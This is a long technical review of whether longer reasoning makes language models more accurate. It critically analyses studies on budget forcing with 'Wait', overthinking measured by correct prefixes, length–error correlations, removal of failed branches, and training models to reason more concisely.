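Accuracy should also stay flat as the reasoning budget rises when a model lacks the facts a question requires. A model can work out 17 × 24 by writing the steps, but it can't work out the year a particular village bridge opened unless something in its training or prompt bears on the date. Reasoning may help it recall a half-remembered fact or rule out an impossible answer, but may also lead it to a confident guess. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao et al., 2025) found that longer reasoning did not reliably make models more accurate on questions that depend on factual knowledge. Newer models may know more facts, but that would raise accuracy at every reasoning budget and need not make longer reasoning more helpful.

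Adding missing information to a prompt can improve scores more than raising the reasoning effort. Philippov and colleagues compared a bare prompt with a fuller one that added, among other things, the neighbouring sentences and synonyms for each sense. At the same high effort setting, the fuller prompt raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 91.8% to 94.2%. With the fuller prompt, going from low effort to the highest setting added only 0.9 points. GPT-5.5 gained 1.0 point from the fuller prompt and 0.6 from the extra effort. In a separate test on two open models, the neighbouring sentences helped more than any other single addition.

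### When the reasoning goes wrong or runs out of room

A model may have all the information it needs and still use it badly. Jiang and Zhai also tested GPT-5.4 on lines of 2,048 people, with 200 questions in two versions. The second version rewords some of the facts, so "Amy is in front of Bob" becomes "Bob is behind Amy".

| Effort setting | None | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording: score | 67.0% | 64.5% | 85.0% | 94.0% |
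| Original wording: reasoning tokens | 0 | 3,623 | 10,230 | 15,130 |
| Reworded: score | 67.5% | 53.0% | 61.5% | 65.0% |
| Reworded: reasoning tokens | 0 | 910 | 7,412 | 16,641 |

On the original wording, low effort did no better than no reasoning at all, but high effort raised accuracy by 27 points. Comparing only the first two settings would have made reasoning look useless. A straight line on a logarithmic axis describes a task like this poorly, because a short piece of reasoning may not get far enough to help.

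On the reworded version, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell close to chance at low effort. At high effort it used an average of 16,641 tokens and did about as well as it had with no reasoning. The token limit can't explain this result, because the model never ran out of tokens. Nor can a lack of knowledge, because it evidently knew the rule, having scored 99.4% at the same setting on reworded lists of up to 1,024 people. The longer lists also used a different mix of wordings, so their length may not be the only cause. It is also unclear from the scores whether the model misread the statements or drew the wrong conclusion from them.

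Many failures on CaveBench also seem to happen after the model has read the pictures correctly. Lin and colleagues examined 100 wrong answers from three models and identified the main cause of each. The model had misread what was visible in 38 cases, applied the physics wrongly in 24, failed to combine evidence from different moments in 31, and given an incomplete or inconsistent final answer in 7. More reasoning is more likely to correct a misapplied law than a misread picture, which may partly explain why Sol gained more on this test than GPT-5.5 did on ActiveVision. Although Sol improved on average, it did worse in places. On one apparatus, its correct answers fell from seven to five out of ten, which could be luck.

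Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 15.5% on the same 200 questions at low effort, 21.5% at medium and 8.0% at high. A drop this large is surprising because CaveBench, unlike some other tests, was not designed to make longer reasoning fail. Lin and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning may lead a model to pick up more details in the pictures and misinterpret them.

A simpler explanation is that the fall may come from a limit on response length and not from the reasoning. Lin and colleagues limited Gemini's first response to 6,144 tokens, and at high effort its responses averaged 5,870. Since none could exceed the limit, most must have come close to it, and many probably stopped before the model had finished. Gemini's reasoning also grew by only 9% from medium to high effort, while Sol's, under a limit of 8,192 tokens, nearly tripled. When a response contained no usable answer, Lin and colleagues asked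 the model once more at low effort, but this raised the number of correct answers at high effort only from 12 to 16.

Jiang and Zhai measured this effect directly on Qwen3.5-27B, an open model. They asked it questions about people in a line and allowed it 24,000 tokens per question. With the original wording, the model finished only 87% of its answers. Every finished answer was correct, but unfinished answers counted as wrong, so it scored 87.0%.

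## Experiments that force models to think longer or cut them short

### What "Wait" added

Budget forcing makes a model answer at a length the experimenter chooses, so unfinished answers no longer distort the score. Muennighoff and colleagues introduced the technique in January 2025 with s1-32B, a model they had trained on 1,000 reasoning traces. Without intervention, it solved 15 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024 (50%). It solved 16 when they blocked its end-of-thinking marker twice, adding "Wait" each time, and 17 (57%) when they did so four times. Accuracy was flat after six blocks, and blocking the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

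The gain is two problems, and larger tests showed little or no improvement. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, adding "Wait" twice left the score at 93.0%. On GPQA Diamond, it raised the score from 57.6% to 59.6%, or about four questions. "Hmm" and "Alternatively" did equally well on GPQA. But when Muennighoff and colleagues blocked the end-of-thinking marker twice without adding any word, the score fell to 55.1% on GPQA and 90.2% on MATH-500. So the effect of forcing a model to think longer depends partly on the inserted text.

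Their chart still shows accuracy climbing over a wide range of lengths, but only its three rightmost points involve "Wait". *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025, not the Wu of *When More is Less*) traced most of the climb to cutting the reasoning short. Qwen2.5-32B, which has no special training in long reasoning, produced the same kind of curve when Wu cut it off earlier and earlier. Such a curve measures how much accuracy a model loses by stopping early, and its highest point is roughly the model's uninterrupted score.

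When Wu added "Wait" once or twice, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's traces stayed at 77.8% on AIME 2024 and kept the same answer about 98% of the time. Three other models gained 2 to 3 points. s1-32B solved one problem after the first "Wait", then lost it and solved a different one after the second. Its score fluctuated beyond four "Wait"s. For every model except s1, Wu sent "Wait" in a new request along with the conversation so far, which is not quite the same as blocking the end-of-thinking marker inside a trace.

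Cutting a trace short can also show how much of the reasoning a model didn't need. Wu found that s1-32B could still give correct answers from the first third of its trace. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) limited Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, to 4,000 tokens. Without budget forcing, it ran out of tokens on 96% of GPQA questions and on every AIME problem. Forcing an answer at the limit added 56 points on GPQA but only 9 on AIME. Some of the GPQA gain comes from guessing among four options, but the model had evidently done enough work to answer many of those questions, while it hadn't for most of the AIME problems.

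### Repeating "Wait" until accuracy falls

*Does Thinking More always Help?* pushed prolongation much further, with three models of 1.5, 7 and 8 billion weights, all trained on R1's output. The tests were MATH-500, AIME 2024 and GSM8K, a set of about 1,300 word problems at primary-school level. These are the results for the smallest model on GSM8K:

| | Model's own length | A few "Wait"s | Many more "Wait"s |
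|---|---|---|---|
| Average reasoning tokens | 385 | 1,100 | 15,980 |
| Accuracy | 82.2% | 87.3% | 70.3% |

With this many questions, the standard error is about 1 point, so neither the rise nor the fall is likely to be due to chance. On MATH-500, the same model's accuracy rose 1.5 points as its traces grew from 2,657 to 4,983 tokens. At 16,109 tokens, its accuracy was 78.3%, compared with 83.2% when its reasoning length was not controlled. Accuracy also rose and then fell for the other models and tests.

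Some of the published examples are clear reversals. In one, the model had to calculate the profit on a house bought for $80,000 and repaired for $50,000. It answered $70,000 at first and again after 5,000 tokens, but −$10,000 after 12,000 tokens. Another example is less convincing because the token limit could have caused the error. Asked to simplify √242, the model reached 11√2 within 256 tokens. When forced to use exactly 2,048 tokens, it was cut off in the middle of a recalculation, just after "242 = 2 \*", and answered 2. The paper counts this as overthinking.

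The paper argues that even the early gains are an illusion. On this account, more thinking spreads a model's answers over a wider range, and a wider range sometimes covers the right answer by luck. Its illustration places answers on a line. The model's answers follow a bell curve with width σ, the reward follows another with width ρ, and their centres are a distance d apart. Writing S for σ² + ρ², the average reward is

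(1/√(2πS)) · e^(−d²/(2S))

The average reward is largest when S = d². If the model's typical answer is far from the right one, widening the spread therefore raises the reward at first and then lowers it. With ρ = 1 and d = 3, the average reward is 0.010 at σ = 0.5, peaks at 0.081 near σ = 2.8, and falls to 0.038 at σ = 10. The centre of the model's answers never moves, so the model has not improved at the task. If d is smaller than ρ, widening the spread only lowers the reward.

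To support this account, the researchers sampled several answers after each "Wait" and measured their entropy, which is zero when all the answers agree and grows as they diverge. On GSM8K, the entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as the traces grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens.

The paper proposes using the tokens for independent attempts and a majority vote instead. On GSM8K, 16,000 tokens are enough for about 41 attempts at the small model's usual length. Voting raised accuracy by 10.1 points over a single ordinary attempt, to about 92%, while using the same number of tokens on repeated "Wait"s lowered it by 11.8 points. This 22-point difference, like the abstract's claim of up to 20% higher accuracy, compares voting with "Wait" at its worst. Voting is about 5 points ahead of the best "Wait" result, 87.3%, and uses about fifteen times as many tokens.

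The paper's own numbers make the early gains hard to explain by randomness. Suppose that a "Wait" replaces a share ε of the model's answers with random ones, which are right with probability u. Accuracy goes from a to (1 − ε)a + εu, which is higher only if u > a. The small model began at 82.2% on GSM8K, so the new answers would have to be right more than 82% of the time, which random numbers would not be. Randomness could still raise the score if it mainly affected questions the model got wrong, but a process that changes wrong answers and leaves right ones alone is close to what people mean by checking. To gain 5.1 points, the model had to correct at least 29% of its wrong answers.

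The voting result supports the same conclusion. If a vote gets 92% right and a single attempt gets 82%, then the model's most common answer is correct on many of the questions that a single attempt gets wrong. On those questions, a narrower spread of answers would raise accuracy and a wider one would lower it.

The entropy figures are also hard to interpret as a spread of final answers. On MATH-500, entropy reached 3.0 while accuracy was still 78.3%. Even if all wrong answers were equally likely, this would require about 90,000 different wrong answers per question if entropy was measured in nats, or 1,300 if it was measured in bits. The measure probably also picked up differences in wording.

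There is good evidence that these small models' performance on mathematics declines after many "Wait"s. Some of the early improvement probably came from the models correcting their mistakes, and the claim that it was only luck is not well supported.

### Demanding an answer after every step

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, looked for the moment when a model first has the right answer. They let the model write its whole trace, split it into steps at the line breaks, and tested every opening portion, or prefix, starting with the empty one. They followed each prefix with a sentence in which the model says it has suddenly found the answer, and then the beginning of an answer box. The model filled in the box, and a second model extracted the result for marking.

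The model could have stopped successfully as early as the first prefix that produces the right answer. Reasoning after that point counts as verbose overthinking if the final answer is right and harmful overthinking if it is wrong, regardless of any answers in between. The harmful rate is the share of all questions for which some prefix produced the right answer but the full trace ended in a wrong one.

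Caldarella and colleagues compared each model's normal accuracy with the accuracy it would have if it always stopped at the first correct prefix. The gap between these accuracies is the harmful rate by definition, so the gap and the rate are a single finding. The table shows the gap in percentage points for five models that reason about pictures.

| Model | AI2D (science diagrams) | VMCBench (multiple choice) | MathVista (mathematics) | MMStar (multiple choice) |
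|---|---|---|---|---|
| DualMind-VLM | 3.9 | 4.4 | 6.6 | 7.1 |
| MM-Eureka | 5.0 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 7.6 |
| ThinkLite-VL | 6.0 | 9.2 | 11.0 | 11.1 |
| VL-Rethinker | 7.1 | 7.8 | 11.9 | 13.7 |
| R1-VL | 7.8 | 8.8 | 14.2 | 12.3 |

The gaps were larger on harder mathematics. R1-VL's gap was 15.7 points on MathVerse, a test with geometry diagrams. The text of the paper reports a gap of 23.3 points for R1-VL on MathVision, which uses competition problems, but the abstract gives 21 as the maximum.

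Two models tested on text alone had even larger gaps:

| Model and test | No reasoning | Full trace | First correct prefix | Steps in full trace | Steps to first correct prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 126 | 29 |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 373 | 30 |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 177 | 31 |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 514 | 145 |

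In all four rows, models scored at least 18 points higher with the full reasoning trace than when they answered immediately. Long reasoning helped these models overall, even if they also abandoned some correct answers along the way.

How often models lose a correct answer depends on what counts as having reached one. Finding the first correct prefix requires the answer key, so Caldarella and colleagues acknowledge that it can't be used as a stopping rule. The method also gives models credit for lucky guesses. A model that switches between options A, B, C and D as it reasons will eventually hit the right one, and the method counts that as a success. If the model then settles on a wrong option, the method counts it as harmful overthinking, although its reasoning may never have supported the right answer.

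Luck could explain much of the harmful overthinking measured on multiple-choice tests. Qwen3's final answer was wrong on 44.2% of the GPQA questions. One blind guess among four options on each of those questions would produce 11 points of harmful overthinking, half the reported gap of 22.1. Three independent guesses per question would produce more than the whole gap, and the average trace had 126 steps. There are far fewer independent guesses than steps, because neighbouring prefixes usually give the same answer, and a model drawn to a particular wrong option will pick the right one less than a quarter of the time. Even so, accuracy at the first correct prefix is closer to pass@k, which counts a question as solved if any of k attempts is correct, than to ordinary accuracy.

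Caldarella and colleagues reply that if luck were the main cause, harmful overthinking would be more common on multiple-choice questions than on free-form ones, where the model has to produce the answer itself. They found the opposite in the picture tests, where models ended up wrong on 24% of the free-form questions they had right at some point and 11% of the multiple-choice ones. The text-only tests showed the same pattern.

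Blind guessing can't explain most of the free-form cases, because a model that could write any number will rarely hit the right one by chance. But a model can also guess from a short list. Halfway through a problem, its trace may contain three candidate values, and if it is suddenly forced to answer, it will sometimes give the correct one before it has any reason to prefer it.

The comparison also uses different questions for the two formats. In the text-only tests, the free-form questions come from AIME and the multiple-choice ones from GPQA. Harder questions produce more wrong final answers, so more answers can count as harmful, whatever the format. Asking the same questions in both formats would be a better test.

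Caldarella and colleagues also repeated the procedure on MathVision with VL-Rethinker, changing the random seed, the wording of the demand and the model that extracted answers. The position of the first correct prefix was highly correlated across the repeats, which chance alone would not produce. But questions that are very easy or never solved would alone produce much of this correlation, because they fall at opposite ends of the scale in every repeat.

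Some of the reversals are real. In one, the model correctly counted six missing bricks in a picture, then reported only two on the right-hand side and changed its total to five. Another model, Qwen3.6-35B, sorted 4,842 harmful traces by cause and attributed most to misread pictures or faulty logic and few to arithmetic. Its instructions included no category for early answers that were right by luck, so the results don't show how common those were.

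The harmful rate is therefore best read as an upper estimate of how often further reasoning makes a model abandon an answer it had reached by sound reasoning. The estimate is probably closer to the true rate for free-form mathematics than for multiple choice.

A usable stopping rule has to work without the answer key. Caldarella and colleagues tried one that stops when the answer has stayed the same for a set number of steps:

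| Stop when the answer is unchanged for | Accuracy | Average steps | Reported harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 66.5% | 17.2 | 10.1% |
| 5 steps | 64.3% | 8.9 | 18.4% |
| 2 steps | 63.2% | 5.1 | 14.1% |

The shortest setting removed 70% of the steps and lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. Caldarella and colleagues conclude from the last column that early stopping reduces verbose overthinking but does not prevent the harmful kind.

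The harmful rates in the last column are inconsistent, though. Accuracy plus the harmful rate is the share of questions for which the right answer appeared at some point, and that share was 76.6% for the full traces but 82.7% with the five-step rule. Cutting a trace short can't add a right answer that the full trace never contained, so the rows must come from different traces or different ways of counting. On the same traces, the harmful rate could be at most 12.3% with the five-step rule and 13.4% with the two-step rule. The drop in accuracy, which doesn't depend on this column, suggests that a stable answer is a poor signal to stop, since this rule lost more right answers than it saved.

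They also compared VL-Rethinker with DualMind-VLM, which its developers trained to decide whether a question needs reasoning. DualMind-VLM wrote half as many steps with nearly the same accuracy, and its harmful rate was 8.6%, compared with 11.1% for VL-Rethinker. The improvement is modest, and the models differ in more than the length of their reasoning.

### A reported peak at 12,000 tokens

In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) used budget forcing on 60 AIME problems at 32 reasoning lengths from 500 to 16,000 tokens. They report that DeepSeek-R1-32B's accuracy peaked at 55.8% with 12,000 tokens and fell to 54.9% with 16,000. That fall of 0.9 points is about half a problem, since each problem is worth 1.7 points. They describe their sampling as deterministic, but a single run on 60 problems can't score 55.8%, because 33 correct answers make 55.0% and 34 make 56.7%.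 Another part of the same table gives an average loss of 0.3 points per 500 tokens over this range, which would make the total fall 2.4 points instead of 0.9.

A worse problem is that their counts of reversals don't match the caption's description. Each row is supposed to include every change of answer from that length up to 16,000 tokens, so the count cannot rise as the starting length increases, and it must be zero at 16,000. But the reported number of right answers turning wrong rises from 31 at 1,000 tokens to 83 at 16,000. Unless Zhou and colleagues explain what they counted, neither the peak nor their claim that reversals outnumber corrections beyond 7,000 tokens deserves much confidence.

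### Past the model's own stopping point

Reasoning models learn from traces in which a settled conclusion usually comes just before the end-of-thinking marker. Repeatedly blocking that marker produces text unlike most of the training data, so a model's behaviour under forcing may be a poor guide to its behaviour when it writes 16,000 tokens without being forced. The word "Wait" may also lead the model to abandon a correct answer by hinting that it is wrong. In the flip model's terms, forcing may change the rates at which answers flip as well as the number of chances to flip.

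Zhou and colleagues tried to answer this objection with 312 traces that R1-32B had extended past 8,000 tokens without being forced to. Between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens, these traces were right 49.8% of the time, compared with 50.1% for forced traces. But the long unforced traces came mostly from hard problems, while forcing lengthens the reasoning on easy and hard problems alike, so the similar scores don't show that length lowered accuracy by the same amount in both groups.

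The objection has less force against the prefix method, because the model writes its full trace without interference and any accuracy it loses by the end is the result of its own reasoning. The early answers are still artificial. A model halfway through a calculation is unlikely to announce that it has solved the problem, and the answer it is forced to give may not match any it would have given on its own. Qwen3's score of 25% on AIME with no reasoning is also surprisingly high for problems with a thousand possible answers. The model may have seen some of the problems in training, or kept working after it was told to answer.

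How long a model reasons before stopping depends partly on its training. Zavidnyi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics with reinforcement learning, allowing 4,000 tokens per attempt and giving no credit to unfinished attempts. When allowed 64,000 tokens per AIME problem, the original model wrote about 27,300 and the trained model about 5,000. The trained model scored 35 points higher than the original with a 4,000-token limit, but 30 points lower with a 64,000-token limit.

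To test whether the trained model was stopping too soon, the researchers removed its final answer and end-of-thinking marker and added "Wait", up to four times. With the 64,000-token limit, scores did not improve on AIME but rose by 2.7 points on GPQA and 5.0 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The researchers concluded that training had compressed the reasoning itself, not merely taught the model to stop early. But the added "Wait"s produced only about 2,600 more tokens, roughly an eighth of the length the AIME traces had lost. This prompted rechecking may be a poor substitute for the 22,000 tokens the original model would have written.

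## Whether long reasoning causes errors or only accompanies them

When a model sets the length of its own reasoning, its traces are usually longer for wrong answers than for right ones. The extra reasoning could be causing the errors, but a hard question can also produce both a long trace and a wrong answer. In that case, shortening the trace would not help.

Suppose a test has 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. The model writes 2,000 tokens on each easy question and gets 90% of them right. It writes 10,000 tokens on each hard question and gets 30% right. Overall, its right answers average 4,000 tokens and its wrong ones 9,000. Length looks harmful, even if making the reasoning somewhat longer or shorter would not change whether the model gets any question right.

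Pooling the questions can even hide a benefit of longer reasoning. If doubling every trace raised accuracy by 5 points in both groups, the model would score 95% on one group at 4,000 tokens and 35% on the other at 20,000. A chart of accuracy against length would still slope downwards.

Researchers have interpreted this pattern in opposite ways. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that on tests of theory of mind (working out what other people believe or intend), errors clustered among extremely long responses, most clearly on the hardest of three tests. It attributes these errors to counterproductive slow thinking. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) reports that wrong answers were also longer on tests of reasoning about pictures, but attributes this to difficult problems needing more exploration. Difficulty probably doesn't fully explain the pattern, because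 Caldarella and colleagues found many questions that prompted long reasoning even though several models could answer them with little or no written reasoning.

### Accuracy in R1's longest answers

Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, had four models answer 150 problems from MATH-500 three times each. They sorted each model's 450 answers by length and divided them into ten bands of 45. These are the results for two of the models:

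| Length band | DeepSeek-R1: average length | DeepSeek-R1: accuracy | Qwen3-30B-Thinking: average length | Qwen3-30B-Thinking: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (shortest) | 141 | 80.0% | 483 | 93.3% |
| 2 | 192 | 91.1% | 652 | 100.0% |
| 3 | 246 | 93.3% | 1,013 | 88.9% |
| 4 | 322 | 93.3% | 1,674 | 77.8% |
| 5 | 403 | 84.4% | 2,043 | 75.6% |
| 6 | 534 | 84.4% | 2,412 | 75.6% |
| 7 | 758 | 84.4% | 2,901 | 71.1% |
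| 8 | 1,359 | 80.0% | 3,887 | 75.6% |
| 9 | 2,580 | 62.2% | 4,961 | 68.9% |
| 10 (longest) | 4,525 | 44.4% | 8,898 | 84.4% |

R1's accuracy fell from 93.3% in its best length bands to 44.4% in its longest. Qwen3's accuracy dropped from 100% to 68.9% before recovering in the last band, so Zhai and colleagues understate the change when they describe it as essentially flat. With 45 answers per band, the recovery could be due to chance.

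The bands mix easy and hard problems, so difficulty could explain much of R1's fall. Zhai and colleagues provide a partial check. When they kept only the R1 answers no longer than the median for problems of the same difficulty level, accuracy rose from 79.8% to 87.6%, which means the longer half scored about 72%. Some of the gap remains within a difficulty level, but there are only five levels, and problems within one can still differ a lot in difficulty.

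Cut-off answers may also contribute. Zhai and colleagues limited responses to 8,192 tokens but did not report how many reached the limit. The effect depends on whether the table's lengths are in words or tokens, which is unclear. The original caption gives them in words, but R1's average across the ten bands is 1,106, the same figure the paper elsewhere gives in tokens.

If lengths are measured in tokens, at most 15 of R1's 45 longest answers can have reached the limit, because all 45 were at least as long as the average answer in the ninth band. Cut-offs then can't explain the whole fall, since the longest band has 22 fewer right answers than the best one. If lengths are measured in words, the limit is around 6,100 words and as many as 24 answers could have reached it, which would be enough to explain the fall. Qwen3's longest band averages more than 8,192 tokens in either case, so the limit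 evidently did not apply to its reasoning in the same way. This difference may explain part of the contrast between the two models.

The paper's main measurement covers only correct answers. Zhai and colleagues looked for the earliest step at which the reasoning so far was enough for a correct answer, much as Caldarella and colleagues did. On average, 61% to 93% of the steps came after that point, depending on the model and test. In one case, R1 had to find where log x² is defined. The first step was enough for a correct answer, but the model wrote 85 more, rederiving the result and discussing what "log" meant.

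These figures measure verbose overthinking. They can't show that length causes errors, because every trace in the sample ended in a right answer. They also depend on which model completes the trace. On MATH-500, Qwen3 didn't need 91% of its steps, but when GPT-4o-mini answered from the same openings, the figure was 31%. The opening step often doesn't contain the answer, but Qwen3 can probably work out the rest without writing it down.

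Zhai and colleagues also offer a proof of why models write so much. If training rewards only correct answers, another attempt can only raise the chance of success, so the best policy never stops early. In their mathematical model, a step may add nothing but can't undo earlier progress, so the proof explains unnecessary reasoning but not harmful reasoning. In practice, a token limit during training can give a model a reason to stop, as it did for the small Qwen model that Zavidnyi and colleagues trained.

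### Long and short attempts at the same question

Comparing several answers to the same question removes differences in difficulty, but an answer may still be long because the model got stuck.

Longer reasoning can improve a model's accuracy even when its longer attempts are less accurate than its shorter ones. Suppose a model attempts one question 100 times. In 80 attempts it finds a good approach, writes 4,000 tokens and is right 90% of the time. In the other 20 it starts with a bad approach, writes 10,000 tokens trying to recover, and is right 40% of the time. If every attempt were stopped at 4,000 tokens, the stuck ones might be right only 10% of the time, and accuracy on the question would fall from 80% to 74%.

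If researchers ask a model for a particular amount of reasoning but then compare the lengths it actually wrote, they still can't tell whether longer reasoning caused the errors. Confusion can lengthen a model's reasoning under any instruction, including on tests designed to make longer reasoning fail.

*Re²* (2026) analyzes 128 answers to each problem and reports that longer answers were less accurate even within individual problems. In the long traces, the model had typically made a critical mistake early, such as choosing the wrong approach, and it rarely recovered however many tokens it wrote. On this account, the early mistake causes both the length and the wrong answer.

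The link between long reasoning and errors depends heavily on when the solver gives up, as a comparison with people shows. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) reanalysed attempts at puzzles about working out how one grid of coloured squares turns into another. On the same puzzle, people who succeeded took about 27% longer than people who failed, while models that succeeded produced traces about 24% shorter than those of models that failed.

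If people tend to stop when they are stuck and models tend to continue, human failures will be short and model failures long, even if extra thinking helps both equally. Some people seem to give up quickly when they see no way forward. Among the failed human attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 changes to the grid and the slowest quarter had 79. The difference in length between human and model failures therefore doesn't show that thinking helps people and harms models.

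The contrast was less clear on a test of relational reasoning. When Wang analysed the model data separately from the human data, successful traces were longer than failed ones, though each model made only five to eight errors. Each model also attempted each puzzle only once, so Wang was comparing different models on the same puzzle. Repeated attempts by one model could give a different result.

Wang proposes a better experiment, which would run the same model on the same question many times and assign each run a token budget at random. Stuck runs would then be equally likely to get a small or a large budget. Budget forcing comes close to this design, but the interruption may itself affect the answer.

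He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, examined on which questions accuracy varies with answer length. They drew 64 answers per question from Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on GSM8K and MATH-500. On questions a model got right between 25% and 75% of the time, accuracy peaked near or slightly below the average length of a correct answer, and was lower for much shorter and much longer answers. On easier and harder questions, accuracy varied little with length.

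This finding follows partly from arithmetic. If a model gets a question right 98% of the time, its long answers can't be much worse than its short ones unless very few of its answers are long. Only 23 of the 500 MATH-500 questions fell in the middle group for the 8-billion-parameter model, which got 357 right on every attempt. The choice of length seems to matter most on these 23 questions, but the comparison can't show whether an attempt failed because it ran too long or ran long because the model was stuck.

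### Removing failed branches

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, examined what makes up the extra text in long traces. They collected 16 answers per question from ten reasoning models, including R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several Qwen3 models. The questions were 300 problems from American mathematics competitions and all of GPQA Diamond.

To remove the effect of difficulty, the researchers compared each answer with the model's average for the same question. A trace of 12,000 characters counts as 2,000 above average if the model's traces for that question average 10,000. They adjusted the scores in the same way, then looked for correlations across all the answers. Questions that a model always or never got right drop out, because they don't have both right and wrong answers to compare.

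For most models, longer traces were less accurate on both tests. Traces in which a larger share of the text checked or restated earlier work were also less accurate, although the reverse was true for Claude on mathematics. The correlations were most consistent on hard mathematics problems. On easier ones, some DeepSeek models occasionally did better with longer traces.

Feng and colleagues then used Claude to turn each trace into a diagram of its steps and mark the attempts that the model had abandoned. The failed-step fraction is the number of steps in abandoned branches divided by the total number of steps. A trace with 16 steps, 4 of them in abandoned branches, has a fraction of 25%. "Failed" here means abandoned, not incorrect, so a model that never notices its mistake can reach a wrong answer with a failed-step fraction of zero.

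Traces that spent a lower fraction of their length on abandoned attempts were more accurate for all ten models on both tests, and this fraction predicted accuracy more consistently than length did. Abandoned attempts make traces longer, which would explain why longer traces tend to be less accurate. On mathematics, nearly all the models were also right more often when the direct route from the problem to the answer had more steps, so extra steps that lead to the answer don't seem to cause the errors.

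The evidence so far is correlational. Feng and colleagues ran two further experiments to test for causes, but only one does. In the other, they generated 64 answers to each question and picked the one with the lowest failed-step fraction. On AIME 2025, this raised accuracy by roughly 5 to 13 points compared with picking at random. Picking the shortest answer also helped most models, but by less. Both methods are useful for choosing an answer, but they don't change how the model produced it, so they would work just as well if failed steps and length were only symptoms of bad reasoning.

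In the stronger experiment, they edited the reasoning in 80 wrong traces from R1 and 160 from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. They located the first and last failed branches in each trace, then had the model continue from three versions of the text: one that ended just after the failed branch, one that ended just before it, and one with a short summary in place of the branch. The model continued each version eight times with no token limit. The table shows how often it reached the right answer.

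| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch removed | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| gpt-oss-120B, first failed branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B, last failed branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Removing a failed branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points. This is stronger evidence than the correlations, where a bad start could lead to both a failed branch and a wrong answer. In the editing experiment, the researchers controlled whether the branch was there and kept the question, model and opening text the same, so a difficult question or a bad start can't explain the difference in accuracy. The text of the branch must have made the model less likely to succeed, even though the model had already abandoned that approach.

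The summaries give some idea of why. In three of the four rows, the model did nearly as well with a summary of the failed branch as with the branch removed. In those rows, most of the harm came from having the full attempt in the text, and little came from the information that the approach had failed. The exception is the first failed branch of gpt-oss-120B, where the summary recovered only 1.5 of the 8.4 points.

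The experiment probably overstates how much failed branches hurt in general, because every trace in it ended in a wrong answer. Any part of such a trace is more likely than usual to contain something misleading, and removing it gives the model another attempt. Removing an equally long stretch of ordinary reasoning would show how much of the gain comes from the new attempt alone. In traces that end in a correct answer, a failed branch may have helped by ruling out a bad approach.

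Failed branches also can't explain most of the errors in these traces. After Feng and colleagues removed a failed branch, 64% to 76% of the continuations still ended in a wrong answer.

### Training models to write less

If length itself causes errors, training a model to write less should make it more accurate. He and colleagues tried several ways of doing this. Rewarding short answers on every question worked at first, but the 4-billion-parameter model's answers later grew longer again, mainly the wrong ones. Rewarding long answers instead produced longer reasoning, but later in training more of it was repetitive.

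Their own method, CARE, decides separately for each question. During training, the model answers a question 16 times, and the program compares the accuracy of the eight shorter answers with that of the eight longer ones. The reward for an answer is

y + d × L/L_max

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, L is the answer's length and L_max is the maximum length. The value of d is −1 if the shorter half was more accurate, +1 if the longer half was, and 0 if they tied. The table gives average accuracy and length on four mathematics tests, including AIME 2025 and 2026.

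| Model | Before training | Trained on correctness alone | Trained with CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 40.1%, 11,586 tokens | 41.2%, 9,049 tokens | 43.8%, 8,154 tokens |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.7%, 11,078 tokens | 54.8%, 7,767 tokens | 57.4%, 6,907 tokens |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.9%, 11,200 tokens | 58.6%, 8,371 tokens | 59.6%, 7,707 tokens |

CARE improved accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 points over training on correctness alone, with about 10% fewer tokens. Using the correlation between length and correctness within each question therefore worked better than ignoring length, even though the method doesn't distinguish answers that are wrong because of their length from those that are wrong because the attempt got stuck.

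The token limit in the tests probably accounts for some of these gains. He and colleagues allowed 16,384 tokens per answer, and the original 8-billion-parameter model averaged 13,176 on AIME 2025, so it must often have come close to the limit or hit it. It scored 45.7%, compared with 68.5% on the same problems in *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026), which allowed 40,000 tokens. The sampling settings also differed, but the limit probably explains most of a gap this large. Some of the gain may therefore come from finishing more answers rather than from better reasoning.

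*Correct, Concise and Complete* also tests this directly with the looser limit. The researchers found that Qwen3-8B's wrong answers tended to be longer than its right ones. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning under different token limits, cutting off any attempt that went over.

| Limit during training | AIME 2025: accuracy | AIME 2025: tokens | MATH-500: accuracy | MATH-500: tokens |
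|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 68.5% | 17,402 | 93.6% | 4,837 |
| 16,000 tokens | 67.0% | 15,707 | 94.0% | 4,388 |
| 8,000 tokens | 61.9% | 12,758 | 93.8% | 3,369 |
| 8,000, then 4,000 tokens | 55.5% | 10,770 | 93.4% | 2,703 |

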